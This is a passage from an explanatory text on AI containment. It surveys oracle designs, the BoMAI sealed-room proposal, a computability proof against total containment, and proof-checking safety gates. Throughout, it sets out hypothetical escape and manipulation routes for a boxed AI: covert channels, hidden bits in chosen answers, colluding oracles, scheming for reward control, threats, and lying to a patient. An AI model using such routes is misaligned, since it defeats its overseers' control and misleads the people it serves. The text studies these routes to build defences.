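*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) restates the problem as one of confinement, in the tradition of Lampson's work on leaky programs, and proposes a protocol for confining an AI more securely. The protocol grades the communication the AI may have with people, so its keepers can begin with very little and allow more in steps. This is consistent with Chalmers's argument, since the protocol allows for a leak and is meant to control its size. But it leaves open any channels the keepers did not intend. In a later essay, *The AI containment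 problem*, Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan and uses it to send Morse code.

Chalmers admired the paper but disagreed with its claim that people should never release the AI, even with good reason to think it benign. He argued that somebody will probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. Yampolskiy thinks long-term confinement is unlikely to succeed, and hopes only that it will give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution before it fails.

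### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worked out two narrow gates in detail. Their worst-case assumptions are that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would get the greatest possible reward from escaping, and that at least one possible message would cause its readers to release it. They also assume that the box itself is perfect, so the AI can only get out through an answer.

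Their low-bandwidth oracle can't send the dangerous message because it can only choose from a fixed list. Its operators might give it a list of companies, for example, and ask which company's shares will do best over the next week. They wait a week and then pay a reward of

R = (N − r) / (N − 1),

where N is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one it chose. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

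The operators can make the list safe by checking every entry, or they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The second method depends heavily on the estimate, and there is no obvious way to make it.

The oracle must also maximize only the reward for its current answer, as in the sealed-room design of Cohen and colleagues. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Two oracles can also do this. Suppose the operators are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can't check either half until they have both, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain from the escape. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions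 that break into small parts, with each part checked and rewarded before the next begins.

Some questions have answers that nobody can check afterwards. For example, a foundation that funds only the research project an oracle recommends will never learn how the others would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a randomly chosen project and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. This makes many more questions possible, but requires a second grant each time.

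### Ten thousand bits, and one

One answer from a list of 1,024 carries ten bits, so 1,000 answers can carry 10,000 bits. A 500-word page of English has about 3,000 characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only around one bit, so the page carries about 3,000 bits. The oracle's 1,000 answers could therefore encode more than three pages of text. A laboratory that asked 20 questions each working day would let that much through in ten weeks.

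This is an upper limit, because a hidden message that used all of the capacity would make the answers conspicuously bad. To avoid notice, the AI could only choose among equally good answers, as with the protein designs. If each question had two such answers, it could hide 1,000 bits in total, which is a third of a page and still more than enough for a set of instructions.

Even without a hidden message, a short answer can have a large effect. If a military commander asks an AI whether a radar signal is an incoming attack, the answer is only one bit, but a wrong "yes" could start a war. If an engineering firm asks an AI to choose one of 1,024 bridge designs, each several hundred pages long, the AI needs only ten bits to select the one with a hidden flaw. It doesn't have to transmit the flaw, which is already in the firm's files.

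An entry on the list is safe only if people could act on it without disaster, even when it is the wrong answer. A limit on length does not ensure this. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth design is meant to stop the AI from escaping, a narrower aim than preventing harm.

The low-bandwidth oracle can also make its own answers come true. If investors hear that it has chosen a company, they may buy the shares and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it, because the oracle is then deciding the outcome rather than predicting it.

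### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other gate allows long answers but removes the reward for manipulating anyone, because the oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, and at random, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone (an "erasure"). An automated system later compares the hidden answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

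For a numerical prediction, the automated system can base the reward on the squared error. If F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer, the average squared error is

E[(F − o)²] = Var(F) + (E[F] − o)².

The oracle can't change the first term on the right, which is the uncertainty in F itself, but it can reduce the second to zero by giving its honest expectation of F. Since the oracle is rewarded only after an erasure, that is the value it expects F to have in a world where nobody reads the answer.

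Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if no prediction was announced, and otherwise earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the oracle's prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle announced 6. An oracle rewarded for matching the profit after its announcement would instead announce 10.5, and it would be right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict the undisturbed profits almost perfectly, though its published predictions stayed wrong. The experiment confirms that the reward scheme works as intended on a simple learner, but it does not test manipulation, because this network could not have attempted it.

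Predictions of an undisturbed world are useful as warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want someone to act on the predictions and keep them from coming true. The paper also proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so the operators can keep all the real answers.

The design requires an automated judge that cannot be manipulated. It also requires a question whose answer will become known even if nobody reads the oracle's. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors will still test the treatment after an erasure. Finally, the operators must not respond to an erasure by putting the same question to another oracle, because the original oracle would anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the other one's answer. Consulting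 a second oracle may be hard to prevent outside a single laboratory. As *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* observes, the existence of one oracle is evidence that others could exist, and a rival firm may be asking its own oracle the same question.

The chemists could use a counterfactual oracle to predict how stable a known enzyme will be, provided they were going to measure it anyway. They could not easily use one to design a new enzyme, because after an erasure somebody would have to make the protein to score it, perhaps with an automated laboratory. The protein would then exist even though nobody had read the oracle's answer.

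The argument also assumes that the AI wants the reward its designers defined, which is a difficulty for any real system. This makes the counterfactual oracle what Bostrom calls an incentive method, and it is only as reliable as the designers' knowledge of the AI's goals. If training had produced some other goal, the AI could still write a long and persuasive answer to advance it. The low-bandwidth oracle is less vulnerable because it restricts the AI to the same list of answers whatever its goal. Using a fixed list and erasures together would give some protection if either failed, but it would also rule out most of the questions people would like to ask.

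### Whether the answers are worth the restrictions

The usual objection to oracles is that they give up too much capability. An oracle can't run an experiment, repair a program or operate a factory, and each of its answers has to wait for a person to act on it. Chalmers expected competition between companies or armies to pressure developers to ignore such constraints. He thought limited systems might be a useful first step, but that somebody would eventually build autonomous ones.

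Yudkowsky raises the opposite objection, that an oracle is still too dangerous. In *Dreams of Friendliness* he argues that a powerful system which doesn't share human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". For example, if its goal is to answer as many questions as possible, it might prefer a world full of simple creatures asking easy ones. An operator who relaxes the restrictions to address the first objection makes this second problem worse.

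Some people nevertheless argue that containment should be the main strategy for safety. They say it can be improved gradually, and that even a partly effective container gives people some time, whereas an AI with partly correct values may still be catastrophic. Containment also gives engineers a definite goal, while nobody knows how long it will take to give an AI the right values. If companies won't accept the cost voluntarily, governments can require them to, as they do with nuclear power stations. To protect staff, supporters of containment would rotate them, keep the AI's output dry, screen out employees who seem easily manipulated, and ensure that nobody who talks to the AI can release it.

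Some of these measures are sensible. If the people who read the AI's answers are not the people who can release it, a persuasive answer has to influence someone who never saw it. The experiments on persuasion also suggest that short, slow messages have less effect. But the claim that partial containment gives people more time holds only for failures they can reverse. If a container holds for a year and then lets out a copy of the model's weights, it has delayed the escape by a year but gives no protection afterward.

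Containment also restricts only the people who choose to use it. Turchin, whose layered design borrowed from nuclear reactors, has since written that most of his ideas are unlikely to work now that many copies of chatbots are running and many models have openly published weights.

Containment limits an AI's usefulness least when people want a few valuable answers and can check each one before relying on it. A new enzyme is a reasonable example, and a mathematical result with a computer-checkable proof is a better one. A laboratory could restrict its most capable research system this way and still get a great deal from it, but a company that sells agents for office work could not, because its customers pay for the actions that an oracle is forbidden to take.

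## A sealed room that ends the episode when its door opens

Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), the sealed-room design of Cohen and colleagues, relies on the timing of the reward for safety. A person can read everything the AI writes and reply to it, whereas the counterfactual oracle earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads.

BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, a program that chooses actions to obtain a high numerical reward. A very capable one might get more reward by seizing control of whatever provides it than by doing its task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) connects this danger to the period over which the program adds up its reward. If it counts all future reward, its best policy includes deceiving people until it can make sure that nobody ever switches the computer off. BoMAI counts only the reward from the current episode.

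### The room and the door

At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen. The operator, who sits in the room, types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. In the protein laboratory, the operator would be a chemist.

No information can leave the room while the door is shut. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer first ends the episode and gives BoMAI a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again. A time limit keeps any episode from lasting forever.

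The causal structure has two paths:

action in episode i → room → reward in episode i

action in episode i → room → outside world → room in episode i + 1 → reward in episode i + 1

The door lies on the second path, between the room and the outside world. It is a one-way gate because an action can affect the outside world through it, but the outside world can then affect only later rewards, not the rewards of episode i.

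Cohen and colleagues include a human operator only to score tasks that nobody knows how to score automatically, such as making a good argument, not to act as a guard.

### What outside influence is worth

If an episode has m steps, numbered from 0, then at step j of episode i BoMAI maximises

V = E[r(i, j) + r(i, j + 1) + … + r(i, m − 1)],

where r is the reward at each step and E is the expected value. The sum stops when the episode does.

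Suppose that an episode has ten steps, so its total reward is at most 10, and that the AI can either work or scheme. If it works, it earns 8 in this episode and in every later one. If it schemes, it spends part of the conversation persuading the chemist to run a certain program after she leaves, so it earns only 7 in this episode. There is a 10 per cent chance that the program gives the AI control of its future rewards, which then rise to 10 an episode. Otherwise the program fails, nobody notices, and the AI earns 8 in each later episode. After scheming, its average reward per later episode is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2.

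| Action | This episode | Each later episode | Total with 100 later episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 8 | 8 | 808 |
| Scheme | 7 | 8.2 | 827 |

BoMAI works honestly because that earns it a reward of 8, while scheming earns 7. An agent that adds up reward over many episodes would scheme if it counted more than five later ones, because five gains of 0.2 make up for the lost point. Good supervision might deter that agent. If the operators permanently switched it off after any failed attempt, it would need a better than 80 per cent chance of success, but it could work honestly until it had that chance. BoMAI has no reason to wait for a better opportunity, because it would still gain nothing from succeeding.

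This is a more extreme version of Bostrom's incentive methods. In his token scheme, each token is worth 1 per cent as much as the one before. If episodes worked the same way, all the later ones together would count for 1/99 of the present one. The gain from scheming would then be worth 0.2/99, or about 0.002, and the loss would be 1, so the AI would work. But if the AI lost nothing in the present episode by scheming, it would scheme to gain the 0.002.

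In that case, BoMAI would have no reason to harm the outside world or to spare it, and its algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily.

### Learning how the world works

BoMAI does not start out knowing that outside influence is useless to it. It has to learn this, and it considers a very large set of world-models. Each world-model ν is a program that takes the history so far and the next action and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. BoMAI gives each one a prior weight w(ν) and updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing a history h:

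w(ν | h) = w(ν) P(h | ν) / Σ w(ν′) P(h | ν′),

where the sum runs over all the models. The average of the models' predictions, weighted in this way, is called the Bayesian mixture. BoMAI uses a mixture to decide when to ask for help, but it plans each episode with the single most probable model.

The help comes from a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who chooses all the actions in some episodes. The probability that the mentor takes over an episode is

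p = min{1, η × IG},

where IG is the amount BoMAI expects to learn from the episode about the world and the mentor's behaviour, and η is a constant. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online post about the design, Cohen explains why BoMAI does not explore by itself. A program driven by curiosity would have to try killing everyone, just to check whether that raised its reward.

BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite, which essentially means p falls faster than 1/√i. If p were i^(−0.6), for example, the mentor would lead only about 600 of the first million episodes, though the requests would never stop completely.

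### Why the prior penalises memory

The episode's rewards are settled once the door opens, but they are stored in a computer, where somebody could still change them. A clever agent might consider tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the memory cell holding its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses such cases with causal diagrams and finds no reason in principle why an advanced learner could not discover exploits like this.

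BoMAI therefore has to choose between two world-models, one in which its reward is the number the operator typed and one in which its reward is whatever number ends up in memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models have made the same predictions, and Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. The prior therefore determines which model BoMAI favors.

A model's prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of memory cells the model may use during an episode. Between episodes it may use unlimited memory. This prior favours models in which the outside world stands still while the door is shut, because they can do all calculations about the outside after the episode ends. A model in which the current reward depends on what the operator will do outside has to calculate those events during the episode.

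If β is 1/2 and the second model needs 20 more cells than the first, its prior weight is lower by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. It stays about a million times less likely than the first as long as the two models make the same predictions.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) made the prior fully explicit in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. They also add log₂ S to ℓ, where S is the number of internal states in the model's program, because doubling the states is as useful as adding one memory cell.

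### The theorem and its assumptions

The safety theorem concerns benign world-models. A world-model is benign if the reward it predicts matches some real quantity that, in episode i, does not depend on outside events caused by that episode's actions. A model is "ε-accurate on-policy after i" if, given the actions BoMAI actually takes, its probabilities for everything from episode i onwards differ from the true ones by at most ε.

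Cohen and colleagues make two numbered assumptions. In them, μ is the true environment, πʰ is the mentor's true policy, and M and P are the sets of world-models and mentor policies that BoMAI considers.

- **Assumption 1 (Prior Support).** μ is in M, and πʰ is in P.
- **Assumption 2 (Space Requirements).** For sufficiently small ε, the following holds with probability 1: for all i, any world-model that is both non-benign and ε-accurate on-policy after i uses more space than μ.

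They also require priors with finite entropy, which is the finite uncertainty mentioned above, and a computer that nobody has tampered with. The theorem, called Eventual Benignity, is

lim(β→0) Pr[∃ i₀ ∀ i > i₀: ν̂(i) is benign] = 1,

where ν̂(i) is the model BoMAI plans with in episode i, and the probability is for BoMAI acting in the true environment. By making the memory penalty severe enough, the designers can make it as likely as they want that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onwards.

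A severe penalty on space makes it very likely that BoMAI eventually settles on models that use no more space than μ. Its models also become ε-accurate as it learns. By Assumption 2, a non-benign model that accurate would need more space than μ, so the models it settles on must be benign.

Cohen and colleagues prove separately, using Assumption 1 but not Assumption 2, that BoMAI's expected reward in an episode eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, to within any chosen margin. They expect BoMAI to do far better than the mentor but have not proved this.

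The safety theorem does not say how large i₀ is, and the operators would have no way of telling when they had passed it. Choosing a smaller β also has a cost. The proof about exploration gives the bound

E[Σ p²] ≤ η × Ent(w) / (w(πʰ) × w(μ)),

where Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior. The true environment uses memory too, so the penalty lowers w(μ) and raises the bound. If μ needs 1,000 cells, halving β divides β^ℓ for the true model by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The actual demand on the mentor could be far below the bound, but a setting that makes BoMAI safer in the limit may make it extremely slow to learn.

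There is little evidence for Assumption 2. Cohen and colleagues looked at a public leaderboard of programs that had learned simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole or walking. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the above-average entries. The networks tended to be wider for tasks with more variables, from 8 units for a pendulum with three variables to 1,600 for a walking robot with 24. But the network for an easier version of the same walking task, also with 24 variables, used only 400. Programmers also choose network sizes largely by habit, so these sizes may not reflect the minimum memory each task requires. Cohen and colleagues claim only to show that the assumption can be tested. A better test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no such data.

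### A leak has to come back

The theorem assumes a sealed room. In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues describe how to build one, at a cost they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by two layers of near-vacuum, two layers of concrete and a Faraday cage, and types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, killing the operator. Cohen and colleagues consider this risk to the operator smaller than the occupational risk of coal mining.

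The argument that the room is sealed depends on three physical assumptions. The first is that information can travel only by matter waves (such as sound), packets of matter, light or gravitational waves. The second is that the operator cannot start a nuclear reaction with only his body and clothes, and the third is that he cannot control any particles he gives off that pass through glass.

A real laboratory would probably seal the room less thoroughly. The consequences of a leak depend on whether its effects can return to the room before the episode ends. If sound escaped through the wall but nothing came back, BoMAI could affect the outside world during the episode but would gain nothing by it. If the chemist had a phone, someone outside could influence her scores before the episode ended. Suppose a successful scheme could now raise the episode's total to 10, and a failed one still yielded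 7. If scheming succeeds with probability p, the expected total is 10p + 7(1 − p), which is more than 8 whenever p is above one in three. BoMAI would then have a reason to scheme, even if it understood its situation perfectly.

### Before the limit

BoMAI could do a great deal of damage before episode i₀, when its world-model may still be wrong. Cohen and colleagues reply informally that BoMAI would quickly learn that its reward stops when the door opens, and that the mentor could teach it this through repetition. Because BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, it would learn this simple fact long before it knew enough to make elaborate plans involving that world. This is plausible, but they concede that it is "hand-waving".

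Cohen offered small prizes for criticism of the first version, and Wei Dai and Paul Christiano won most of the money. Dai won the largest prize, $120, for objecting that a short program might predict the room accurately by simulating a civilisation whose members work out what BoMAI will see next. These members could give correct predictions until it suited them to stop. The published version has an entirely new prior and drops two of the first version's four assumptions. The new prior gives less weight to Dai's program if the simulation has to run during an episode.

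In another exchange under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a commenter argued that the memory penalty was unnecessary for a result about the limit. Each time BoMAI acted on a false belief about tampering, the commenter reasoned, its prediction would fail and the belief would lose weight, so this could happen only a finite number of times. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof of safety that did not rely on BoMAI trying dangerous things first. He was right to want this, because a finite number of attempts to take control is still dangerous if one could succeed. But the commenter doubted that the penalty achieved this, since BoMAI could go wrong in other ways that resemble memory tampering.

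### What the operator carries out

The gate does not check what the operator takes through the door. In the protein laboratory, the chemist gives a score before anyone has made the enzyme, and BoMAI maximises that score, so a convincing bad sequence scores as high as a good one. She can report the test results in the next episode, but they cannot change the score she has already given.

The zero reward for leaving early creates another problem. One commenter imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. If he does, and he asks at the third of ten steps, an honest reply would make him leave and lose BoMAI up to seven points, so BoMAI would tell him he was fine. Cohen accepted that the design works only for tasks that an operator can score without leaving the room.

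Cohen and colleagues regard deception as manageable, because operators who discover a bad answer can adjust the system and try again. They suggest asking in a later episode for the best argument against the earlier answer. *Can you give some intuitions about why the system uses a human*, a discussion of the post, objects that BoMAI also optimises the second answer to sound good. The operators would need a third episode to argue against the second answer, and so on. They would also need a new answer wherever one failed, so the search would grow exponentially.

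The 2021 paper proposes two variants that might help. In one, two AIs in the same room argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and the operator decides who wins. Both lose if the door opens early, so neither could win by gaining power outside. The hope is that an intelligent opponent will usually expose a false argument.

In the other variant, the operator gives no reward. At the end of an episode, he states the probability q that some event will happen, and the AI's score is log q if it happens and log(1 − q) if it doesn't. In natural logarithms, raising his estimate from 0.5 to 0.9 improves the score from −0.69 to −0.11 if the event happens, but lowers it to −2.30 if it doesn't. The AI therefore does best by making him well informed. It predicts the event as if its own actions could not affect the outcome, so it would not try to make the event happen.

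Adjusting the system before the next episode is a reasonable response to an enzyme that does nothing, but it comes too late if the protein is toxic and the chemist has already released it. Yudkowsky raises a related difficulty in a comment on the online essay *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*. If people ask a short-sighted system to design something powerful, the design must work towards distant effects, whatever goals the system has. The room doesn't contain those effects once the operator takes the design outside.

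BoMAI could also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gave it a high score. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can prevent it from carrying out any threat by doing nothing after he leaves. This reply works well against threats about the future. It is weaker if BoMAI claims that an enzyme from last month is dangerous and that only BoMAI knows the remedy, because doing nothing might then be the wrong choice.

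### The distance from present-day agents

Nobody can run BoMAI, because Assumption 1 requires it to simulate the entire world alongside a vast number of alternatives. It would also have to compare every possible plan for the episode, and even two choices at each of 100 steps give 2¹⁰⁰ plans, or about 10³⁰. Cohen and colleagues say the design is not practical. They compare it with minimax, the exhaustive method of game analysis that came before practical programs such as AlphaZero. Cohen expected a usable version to search only a sample of plans, and accepted that somebody would have to check whether such shortcuts invalidated the safety result.

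Current training already has episodes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time-out. *ECHO* (2026) describes recent methods that reward agents for the outcome of a task after many turns of using tools. But when an agent has a browser, the door is in effect open for the whole episode, because the agent can affect the outside world and the outside world can affect whether it succeeds.

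BoMAI's algorithm is designed to maximise the current episode's reward. A neural network trained on such rewards may, like the counterfactual oracle, learn a different goal, perhaps one that concerns what happens after the episode. The theorem does not cover this possibility.

*MONA* (2025) brings the idea closer to present methods. It trains an agent to look only a short way ahead, while an overseer who considers the longer term approves or disapproves of each step. This removes the incentive to build up to a reward hack over many steps. Lengthening the horizon generally improves performance but weakens safety.

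*MONA* offers no guarantee, even for a perfect optimiser. An agent may take the first step of a harmful plan because that step earns a high reward by itself, and then be close enough to the rest of the plan to see that it would be rewarded too. In the earlier example, scheming earned the AI 7 points in the current episode, one less than the alternative. If scheming had earned 8.5, an agent that considered only that episode's reward would have chosen it.

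## Whether a superintelligence can be contained in principle

Cohen and colleagues proved that one particular design would eventually have no reason to reach outside its room. Alfonseca and colleagues, by contrast, proved a theorem that they take to rule out the total containment of any superintelligence. The theorem belongs to computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer program can answer at all.

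Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a laboratory that has safely contained a superintelligence and wants to decide when to let it act. The laboratory would like a program that reads the AI's code and a description of the world, then predicts whether anyone will come to harm. They show that no such program can be right in every case.

### The program that defeats the checker

The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program T will finish or run forever on input I. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure Halt(T, I) can do this correctly for every program and input. If one existed, a programmer could use it to write a program that reads the code of any program P, checks whether P would finish when given its own code as input, and then does the opposite, running forever if P would finish and stopping if P would run forever. Given its own code, this program would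 finish if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction.

Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the question of harm to this one in four steps.

1. Assume that somebody has written a function Harm(R, D). For any program R and input D, it returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not, and it always finishes. A second function, Control(R, D), runs R only if the answer is FALSE.
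2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), with two lines. The first line runs T on I. The second runs HarmHumans(), a routine that is certain to harm people within a finite time.
3. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore harms people only if it gets to its second line, which happens only if T finishes.
4. It follows that Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is TRUE exactly when T halts on I. Anyone who had Harm could use it to solve the halting problem. Nobody can solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

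The argument's extension from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence relies on three assumptions: the superintelligence can run any program a computer can run, its input can be as complicated as the state of the world, and it can take at least one harmful action.

These assumptions have very little to do with intelligence. A laptop with unlimited memory and a connection to something dangerous would also meet them. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar point when they note that people run billions of programs, including those on their phones, without proof that none will start a nuclear war. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory can't settle the matter.

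Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A closed machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so if it is still running after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. But even 1,024 bytes of memory allow about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, so the exception has no practical use.

### What the theorem leaves open

IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the researchers, announced the result in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*. In it, the institute claimed the researchers had shown that it "would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI", but the theorem is much weaker than that.

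Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligence as containable if some strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". The impossibility result depends on this second condition. A laboratory that never let the AI act would meet the first condition but not the second. The proof even assumes that isolation works, since T is harmless in step 3 only because it can't affect anything outside.

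A gate is sound if everything it passes is safe, and complete if it passes everything that is safe. The theorem shows that no gate which always reaches a decision can be both. But a gate can be sound if it refuses whatever it cannot verify, including anything that takes too long to check. Alfonseca and colleagues rightly conclude that even in the best case a laboratory would have to accept some errors when it decides whether a machine is harmful, but the theorem allows all of those errors to be refusals of something safe.

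A gate that blocks everything is sound, so soundness alone is easy to achieve. The practical question is how many useful things a sound gate can let through.

### A checker that only accepts bounded loops

A small programming language shows how this works. It has arithmetic, if-statements and one kind of loop, "repeat k times", where the programmer has to write k as a fixed number. The checker reads a program without running it, multiplies the counts of loops that sit inside one another, and adds up the total. For example, a loop of 1,000 that contains a loop of 200 with five steps in it can take at most

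1,000 × 200 × 5 = 1,000,000 steps.

If the laboratory's limit is ten million steps, the checker passes the program. Every program it passes is certain to halt, and the checker does not have to solve the halting problem.

The checker also rejects many harmless programs. For example, it blocks a program that halves a number until it falls below 1. The program will finish, but an "until" loop isn't a bounded loop. If the programmer knows the number is below a million, she can rewrite the loop as "repeat 20 times", because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and the new version will pass.

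Other refusals are harder to work around. One famous program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one, repeating until it reaches 1. Nobody knows whether it finishes for every starting number. The checker can handle the program without resolving that question, either by refusing it or by passing a version that stops after 10,000 rounds.

This checker guarantees that programs halt, but a program that halts can still be harmful. A second rule could refuse any program that contains HarmHumans(). Together, the two rules would block every version of HaltHarm, including the harmless ones in which T runs forever, without anyone having to work out which versions are harmful. Real harms are harder to block because they aren't labeled. The protein-designing AI outputs a string of letters, which contains no HarmHumans() call for the second rule to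 detect.

The Linux operating system has a gate of this type. Users can load small programs into its core, but only if a verifier can show that they will finish and stay within their permitted memory. The verifier rejects some safe programs, which programmers complain about. Security researchers have also found errors in the verifier that let unsafe programs through, so the gate is reliable only if its code is correct.

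### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published the main reply to the theorem, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply points out that the theorem concerns a procedure for judging every possible program, whereas engineers only need to know about the particular program they are working on. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

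Research on busy beavers supports this reply, although Alfonseca and colleagues use them to show how hard the problem is. A busy beaver is a very small program that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before it halts. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021 the five-state case was still open because about 40 programs seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them and showed that the 1989 champion, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, is the winner. Their proof covered about 17 trillion possible programs and was written in a form that a computer could check. The six-state case remains open, and settling some of its programs would require solving problems much like the one about tripling and halving.

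Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the reply about particular programs. They argue that formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets its specification, works only for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They add that a superintelligence would have to be unrestricted to help with epidemics or climate change. CSER answers that even a very capable AI need not run arbitrary programs as subroutines. The problems people care about aren't arbitrary, and an AI solving them would mostly run programs that were likely to finish and to help.

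CSER is right about the logic, but its example of a predictable program is one that prints a sentence and stops, whereas modern AI agents continually write and run new programs. Engineers can put a time limit on each program to ensure that it halts, but they still can't easily predict what it will do before then. CSER concedes that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

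Both sides argue about whether anyone can verify the AI itself. A gate can instead check each action the AI proposes. The AI can then be as general and opaque as its makers want, as long as everything that leaves the container is in a form restricted enough to check.

### Gates that demand a proof

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It takes some effort to find by hand two numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is correct. The person checking does not have to trust whoever supplied the numbers, or know how they found them.

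Formal proofs, in which each statement follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, have the same asymmetry. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but a short program can check it line by line. A superintelligence might find proofs that no human could, but it could not get an invalid one past a correct checker. The checker is therefore reliable even if the AI is dishonest or more intelligent than its users.

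Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro built a safety proposal on this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They want powerful AI systems to write programs along with proofs that the programs obey human-written requirements. Hardware would carry out an action only if it came with a valid proof. In the protein laboratory, the machine that makes DNA would check a proof with every order. They also suggest extracting what a neural network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code, because nobody knows how to prove much about the network directly.

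David Dalrymple and colleagues described the general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable; and
- a **verifier**, which produces a checkable proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may instead set an upper limit on the probability of harm.

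Suppose the protein laboratory grows its enzyme in a tank of bacteria and lets an AI control the heater. The world model is that the heater raises the temperature x by at most one degree a minute, and that the temperature does not rise when the heater is off. The safety specification is that x must never exceed 40 °C. A gate sits between the AI and the heater, and every minute it lets the AI switch the heater on only if x is 39 or less. The proof has two cases:

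if x ≤ 39, then after a minute x ≤ 39 + 1 = 40;

if 39 < x ≤ 40, the heater is off, so after a minute x is still at most 40.

A tank that starts at or below 40 °C therefore never gets hotter than that. The proof does not depend on how the AI makes its decisions, so it holds for a neural network that nobody understands, and even for one that is trying to kill the bacteria by overheating them.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million to develop this approach in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The programme's central idea was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI systems' proposed actions against a world model before they took them. The intended uses included balancing electricity supply and demand on a power grid, where engineers already have good mathematical models and a clear idea of what counts as failure.

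### What a proof leaves out

On a hot afternoon, sunlight through the laboratory window could warm the tank while the heater was off. The temperature could then pass 40 °C even though the proof was valid, because the world model omitted sunlight. An incomplete world model is the most serious weakness of these schemes, because a capable AI might look for the effects that its designers left out.

Supporters reply that a world model can use cautious ranges in place of single values. The laboratory could assume that the temperature rises by up to half a degree a minute with the heater off, and install a cooler. A monitor could also compare the real temperature with the model's predictions and switch to a simple backup controller as soon as they disagreed. This works well for a tank, where the error shows up within minutes and turning on the cooler is always safe. If an AI advises a government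 or releases an organism, the method is less effective because the error may take years to appear and there may be no safe state to return to.

Some harms are also very hard to specify. The chemists would like a proof that a new protein isn't toxic, but toxicity depends on the dose, the species, and how the protein interacts with thousands of others. Nobody can write a formula for this and be confident that it covers everything. The usual reply is to use a narrower specification that errs on the side of refusal, such as allowing only sequences within a few changes of an enzyme with a long record of safe use. Even this relies on biology, not mathematics, since a single change can sometimes give a protein a new property. It would also rule out most of the novel enzymes the chemists wanted the AI for.

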